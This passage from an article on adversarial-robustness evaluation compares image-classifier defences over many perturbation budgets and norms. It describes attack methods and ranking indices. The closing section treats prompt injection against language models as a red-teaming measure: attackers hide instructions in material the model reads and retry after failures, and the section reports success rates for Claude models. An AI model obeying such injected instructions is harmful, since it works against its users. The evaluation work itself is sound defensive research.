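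*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) derives a trade-off of this sort for learning methods in general, under certain assumptions about the data. It analyzes how well a method can do under attack when its ordinary error may exceed the lowest possible error by only a limited amount. Over a middle range, loosening this limit allows lower error under attack. Beyond that range, loosening it further no longer improves the rate.

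Clean accuracy is the point on the curve where the budget is zero. It deserves far more weight than robust accuracy at, say, 3/255, because in most uses almost no inputs have been tampered with. The break-even formula in the previous section gives it that weight, but uses only one other point on the curve.

### Curves in another norm

A crossing in ℓ∞ doesn't imply one in ℓ2. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the budget. With weights (3, −4), every ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 7/5 of the ℓ∞ distance, so an ℓ2 budget of 1.4 has the same effect as an ℓ∞ budget of 1.

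But each classifier has its own stretching factor. The classifier with weights (1, 0) has a factor of 1, so its curve stays where it is while the other classifier's curve moves. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

With a curved boundary, changing the norm can even change the shape of the robust accuracy curve. Göpfert and colleagues use a parabolic boundary and place every input at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Robust accuracy in ℓ2 falls from 100% to zero at a budget of 1. In ℓ∞ and ℓ1 it falls in several steps, because the inputs lie at different distances from the boundary in those norms.

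The order of the CIFAR-10 networks also depended on the norm. A network that combined adversarial training with the margin penalty for ℓ2 was more robust than MMR-UNIV at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, both of which are typical test budgets. The version trained for ℓ∞ had better curves than MMR-UNIV in both norms, although Croce and Hein had designed MMR-UNIV to protect against perturbations in all ℓp norms. However, they were aiming for provable robustness, which a test with attacks doesn't measure.

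### A bend near the training budget

A curve can also show whether training has fitted a network to one budget. Risse and colleagues drew curves for MMR + AT networks on several data sets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where the training budget was 0.1, the slope changed at about 0.1. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to the budget. Training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough from the images to pass a test at 0.1.

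The margin penalty gives a plausible mechanism. For an image at distance d from the decision boundary, that part of the penalty is

max(0, 1 − d/γ)

where γ is a distance that the developer chooses. With γ = 0.1, an image at distance 0.05 adds 0.5 to the training loss. An image at 0.1 adds nothing, and neither does one at 0.3, so the penalty gives no reason to move the boundary beyond 0.1. The part for the region's edge works the same way. Adversarial training has a similar limit, since its attacks never go beyond ε, and Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network lost accuracy sharply just past its training budget of 0.3.

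A curve can bend even when training succeeds. A network that met its developer's goal exactly would have many distances slightly above ε, so its curve would bend there. The bend is a weakness if attackers can use perturbations larger than ε. Model B would be an excellent choice against attackers who could never exceed 8/255, but it gets every input wrong at 10/255, so it would be a terrible choice if they could sometimes reach that budget.

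Risse and colleagues don't report a similar bend for CIFAR-10. Their MMR + AT network got 42% of test images wrong at 1/255, half its training budget, so it probably had too few images with distances just above 2/255 to produce one. Ding and colleagues' results also show no bend for the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, which lost 21 points between 4/255 and 8/255 and 20 points between 8/255 and 12/255. Fitting to the budget may therefore be a smaller problem for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, at least with ordinary adversarial training. An evaluator can check any network for this problem by testing it both at its training budget and slightly above.

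## Thirty defences compared over all budgets

Risse and colleagues tested very small networks using an attack weaker than AutoAttack, so the reversals they found might not carry over to better networks and stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) drew robustness curves for 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They tested each network on 1,000 images in each of four norms (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) and ranked the networks by the area under the curve, which doesn't require choosing a budget. The network that leads on ImageNet at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 comes fourth by area. On CIFAR-10, however, ranking by area gives almost the same ℓ∞ order as ranking at 8/255.

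### From one distance per image to a whole curve

An evaluator has to rerun a fixed-budget attack for every point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, instead estimates each image's distance to the nearest error, so one search per image gives the whole curve, as the ten distances did for model A.

Scionis and colleagues built APGDmin, a minimum-norm attack, from Auto-PGD. It first treats the network as a linear classifier and estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the correct class's lead by the dual norm of the gradient. If the correct class leads by 0.6 and the lead can shrink by 0.1 for each 1/255 of perturbation, the first budget is 6/255. The attack then takes gradient steps and adjusts the budget after each one. If the perturbed image is misclassified, the budget shrinks towards the smallest successful perturbation found so far; otherwise it grows.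 The adjustments get smaller over the run, so the search settles close to the boundary.

Like any attack, it can miss the smallest perturbation, so a measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

### Scoring attacks by area

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean distance. In a test set of ten inputs, an input at distance 7 adds a tenth to the height of the curve from ε = 0 to ε = 7, which adds 0.7 to the area. The total area is 6.8 for model A and 7.5 for model B, in units of 1/255.

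If two attacks on the same network give different areas, the smaller area is closer to the truth. Cinà, Rony and colleagues used this in *AttackBench* to compare 102 versions of 20 attacks on nine networks. Their software counts each time an attack runs the network or calculates a gradient through it, and stops every attack at the same limit. It also keeps the smallest harmful perturbation each attack has found, whereas many attack programs return only the last one.

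Nobody knows the true distances, so AttackBench takes the shortest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. It then scores an attack by how close it comes to this combined result:

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − the attack's area) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − the combined area)

Here ε₀ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. An attack that never fools the network within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the combined result on every image scores 1.

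Suppose attack P finds the right distance for every input to model A except one, for which it returns 9 instead of 7. P's area is then 7.0 instead of 6.8. Model A has a clean accuracy of 90% and its curve reaches zero at 14, so the first term is 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, and P's optimality is (12.6 − 7.0)/(12.6 − 6.8), or about 0.97.

Implementations of the same attack can score very differently. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that Auto-PGD had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An evaluator who used the worse version could greatly overstate a network's robustness.

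### Combining attacks under a query limit

Different attacks fail on different inputs. Suppose attack Q finds the right distance for the input on which P failed, but returns 12 for the input at distance 10, so its area is also 7.0. If an evaluator runs both attacks and keeps the shorter distance for each input, the area falls to the correct 6.8.

Running every available attack would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues look for a good combination within a fixed number of queries per image. They start with seven minimum-norm attacks, although not all of them work in every norm. All seven can aim at a particular wrong class, five can also start from random points, and a single run can use up to 1,000 queries. Their algorithm builds the combination as follows:

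1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every possible run, calculate how much more queries would raise the combination's average optimality.
3. Divide each gain by the number of queries it needs, and make the addition with the highest result.
4. Repeat until the queries run out or nothing helps.

A run that adds 0.4 points of optimality for 200 queries therefore beats one that adds 1 point for 1,000. Scionis and colleagues saved the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. The largest ℓ∞ version spends 7,500 of its 12,000 queries on APGDmin, split between two losses.

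They chose the combinations using 17 of the 30 networks and checked them on the other 13. Average optimality differed between the two groups by less than 0.4 percentage points in every norm, so the choice had not overfitted to the first group.

A developer can use the smaller combinations to reject a weak network early. One CIFAR-10 network's ℓ∞ curve after 4,000 queries per image lay entirely below another's after 12,000. More queries can only lower a curve, so the first network could not catch up with the second under the same test. This doesn't prove that the first network is less robust, because both curves are only upper bounds and a different attack might lower the second network's curve.

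### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank networks, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with an imaginary network that is as robust on every image as the best real one. They call its curve the defense frontier. Here is the calculation for models A and B, pairing the inputs in the order listed:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
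| Model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 8.3 |

The Defense Optimality Index is a network's area divided by the frontier's area. It is 6.8/8.3 = 0.82 for model A and 7.5/8.3 = 0.90 for model B.

These values depend on which inputs are hard for each model. If model B's distances were in reverse order, the frontier would rise to 10.2 and the indices would drop to 0.67 and 0.74. Model B would still be ahead, because both areas are divided by the same number. Adding a very robust third model would also lower both indices without changing their order.

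The ranking is therefore a ranking by mean distance, the measure that Carlini and colleagues described in 2019. The frontier adds a sense of scale, since an index of 0.82 means that always using the more robust model for each image would give a mean distance about 22% larger than model A's. The main improvement since 2019 is in the attacks that estimate the distances.

### Rankings at one budget and over all budgets

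Scionis and colleagues label the ImageNet networks I1 to I10. Their developers trained all ten against ℓ∞ attacks. The six most robust at 4/255 are:

| Network | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (AutoAttack) | Place | Index | Place by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3 | 53.9% | 1 | 75.0% | 4 |
| I9 | 53.8% | 2 | 83.9% | 1 |
| I10 | 53.0% | 3 | 82.0% | 2 |
| I4 | 51.3% | 4 | 79.5% | 3 |
| I2 | 46.0% | 5 | 65.9% | 6 |
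| I1 | 45.2% | 6 | 74.1% | 5 |

I3 leads I9 at 4/255 by one image in a thousand. Sampling error is about 1.6 points at this accuracy, so the test can't really determine which of the top three is best. The index separates them much more clearly, since I9's mean distance is 12% larger than I3's. The other four networks have the same places in both rankings.

The differences are larger for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2. The table gives six of the 20 networks, which Scionis and colleagues label C1 to C20:

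| Network | Trained against | Robust accuracy at 0.5 (AutoAttack) | Place | Index | Place by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| C2 | ℓ2 | 73.4% | 2 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 70.9% | 5 | 58.3% | 9 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |

C8 rises from 14th to third. C19 is 12 points more accurate than C9 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but C9 is ahead at larger budgets and has a slightly larger area.

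Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks by AutoAttack at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks shifted by at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks shifted by at least two.

Counting how many places networks move in the ranking overstates the instability. Seventeen of the CIFAR-10 networks have ℓ2 robust accuracies between 58% and 77% at a budget of 0.5, so a change of a few percentage points can move a network several places. At very small budgets the ranking approaches that for clean accuracy, so some of the movement reflects the familiar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. At very large budgets only a few images are still classified correctly, and the ranking can depend on one or two of them.

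### Where the single budget holds up

RobustBench's main ranking, for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, changes little when networks are ranked by index instead of by robust accuracy at 8/255. No network moves more than two places. C6, a network from 2021, moves the most, from third to first. It is 1.3 points behind the two leaders at 8/255 but has a larger area, so it must be ahead of them at some other budgets.

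According to Scionis and colleagues, only one pair of networks changes order beyond the reference budget in ℓ∞. On ImageNet, I3 leads I1 at 4/255, but I1 leads at larger budgets. Other pairs must also change order, because I9, I10, I4 and I2 all lie between I3 and I1 at 4/255. Once I1 has overtaken I3, each of these four must be either above I3 or below I1, so each has swapped places with at least one of them. Perhaps Scionis and colleagues counted only pairs that keep the same order at every budget up to 4/255. Either way, their ℓ∞ evidence for reversals is weaker than their ℓ2 evidence.

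AutoAttack also remains slightly stronger at its own ℓ∞ budgets. The table compares it with the 12,000-query combinations on the 13 networks that played no part in choosing them:

| Norm | Combination at least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the reference budget | Mean robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
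| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. In ℓ∞, four of the five results in the middle column are ties, and the combination beats AutoAttack on one network, by 0.2 points. In ℓ2, the combination is clearly better. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, it lowers I3's robust accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

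The comparison over whole curves may be a little unfair to AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below the line between two points, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. This could affect some of the differences in ℓ∞, which are often only a few tenths of a point.

The query counts are also hard to compare. For C19, AutoAttack needed about 6,700 queries per image to test one ℓ∞ budget, while the combination used 12,000 to produce the whole curve. For somebody who needs only the accuracy at 8/255, AutoAttack therefore takes fewer queries, and it is slightly more reliable. The new combinations also use only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the robustness of networks that obscure their gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which can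 find adversarial examples for some of those networks without using gradients.

### The choice of norm remains

The index removes the need to choose ε within a norm, but a defence's rank still depends on the norm. C6 is first in ℓ∞ and between 13th and 16th in the other three norms. C8, which its developers trained against ℓ1 attacks, is first in ℓ1, third in ℓ0 and ℓ2, and 16th in ℓ∞. Even C9, whose training covered three norms, ranges from second in ℓ0 to 15th in ℓ∞.

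These changes are much larger than the changes between budgets in ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, a developer who isn't sure how attackers will alter images would learn more from testing a second norm than from testing more ℓ∞ budgets. The ImageNet networks are more consistent, with I4, I9 and I10 in the top four in every norm.

### What an area hides

Two networks can have almost the same area under the curve but differ widely in accuracy at a given budget. I3 and I1 have ℓ∞ indices of 75.0% and 74.1%, yet I3 is nearly nine points more accurate at 4/255, so a developer who expects attacks of that size should choose I3. Scionis and colleagues similarly advise users to consider where on the curve they need robustness.

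An area also gives every budget the same weight. One image with a distance of 40/255 adds as much as five images with distances of 8/255. But at 40/255 an attacker can make some CIFAR-10 images from different classes identical, so robustness there may matter little. Clean accuracy is a single point, so it adds nothing to the area by itself.

The area under the curve can be badly misleading. The classifier that labels every image "cat" has 10% accuracy at every budget, so its area is 25.5 in units of 1/255 even if we stop the curve at 255/255, the largest possible ℓ∞ change. That is more than three times the area of model A or model B.

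McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, avoid this problem by counting the area only while accuracy stays at or above a threshold τ. Below the threshold, they assume that nobody would use the classifier. Their example is a program that reads handwritten addresses, which might cost a business more than it saves once it gets over 5% of them wrong. The "cat" classifier scores zero at any threshold above 10%. For models A and B, the results are:

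| Threshold τ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 85% | 1.8 | 0 |

Model B wins at thresholds up to 80%, but it fails any higher threshold even without an attack, because its clean accuracy is only 80%. McCoppin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among four CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary network scored highest at thresholds above about 95%, and one trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 scored highest between 85% and 95%. At lower thresholds, networks trained at larger budgets scored highest.

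The evaluator now has to choose τ instead of ε. This may be easier, because a business often knows what accuracy it needs but rarely knows how large an attacker's perturbations will be. McCoppin and colleagues suggest default thresholds a little above the accuracy of random guessing, at 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand. These are much less helpful, because few people would call an image classifier usable at either level. A sharp threshold of 50% also gives full credit for 50% accuracy and none for 49.9%, so they propose studying softer thresholds.

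Their general formula deals with the equal weighting as well:

robustness = ∫ (accuracy at ε, or 0 if it is below τ) × p(ε) dε

Here p(ε) is the probability that a perturbation of size ε will occur. McCoppin and colleagues use equal probabilities when they know nothing about the application, but a user who knows more can choose better ones. With no threshold, putting all the probability on 8/255 gives robust accuracy at 8/255, and putting it all on zero gives clean accuracy. Dividing it between the two gives the overall accuracy used earlier to find break-even shares of attacked inputs. Model A has higher overall accuracy than model B as long as attackers with a budget of 8/255 perturb fewer than 20% of inputs, even though model B has the larger area.

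Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, measure confidence instead of counting correct answers. If an attack leaves the correct class with probability P, and there are m classes, they calculate

normalised confidence = 1 + ln P / ln m, or 0 if this is negative

The confidence is 1 when the network is certain of the correct class and 0 when it gives that class no more than an equal share of the probability. The adversarial hypervolume adds up this confidence over a range of budgets. Guo and colleagues used ten steps up to 8/255 in their ℓ∞ tests, so the measure still depends on a chosen maximum and ignores larger budgets.

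The hypervolume can also rank networks differently from robust accuracy. A network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* had 72.35% robust accuracy at 8/255 and a hypervolume of 0.70. A network by Sehwag and colleagues had 60.27% robust accuracy but a hypervolume of 0.75. Guo and colleagues suggest that the more robust network is less confident, and that this may even be a good sign. If so, a higher hypervolume isn't necessarily better.

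Like the cross-entropy loss, this measure depends on the scale of the network's scores. For the scores 4, 2 and 1 used earlier, the normalised confidence is about 0.85, and doubling every score raises it to 0.98. With ten classes, an image of a cat can add 0.48 even when the network wrongly answers "dog" with a probability of 0.6 and gives "cat" only 0.3. The hypervolume is therefore a poor substitute for the area under the robustness curve, though it may be useful for studying confidence.

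### Attempts as a budget for language models

Tests of language models can use the number of attempts as the attacker's budget. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads and can try again after a failure. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for this in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 3.0% of the time, so the rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for more. VentureBeat reports a far larger rise for Opus 4.6, from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, in a test where the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards.
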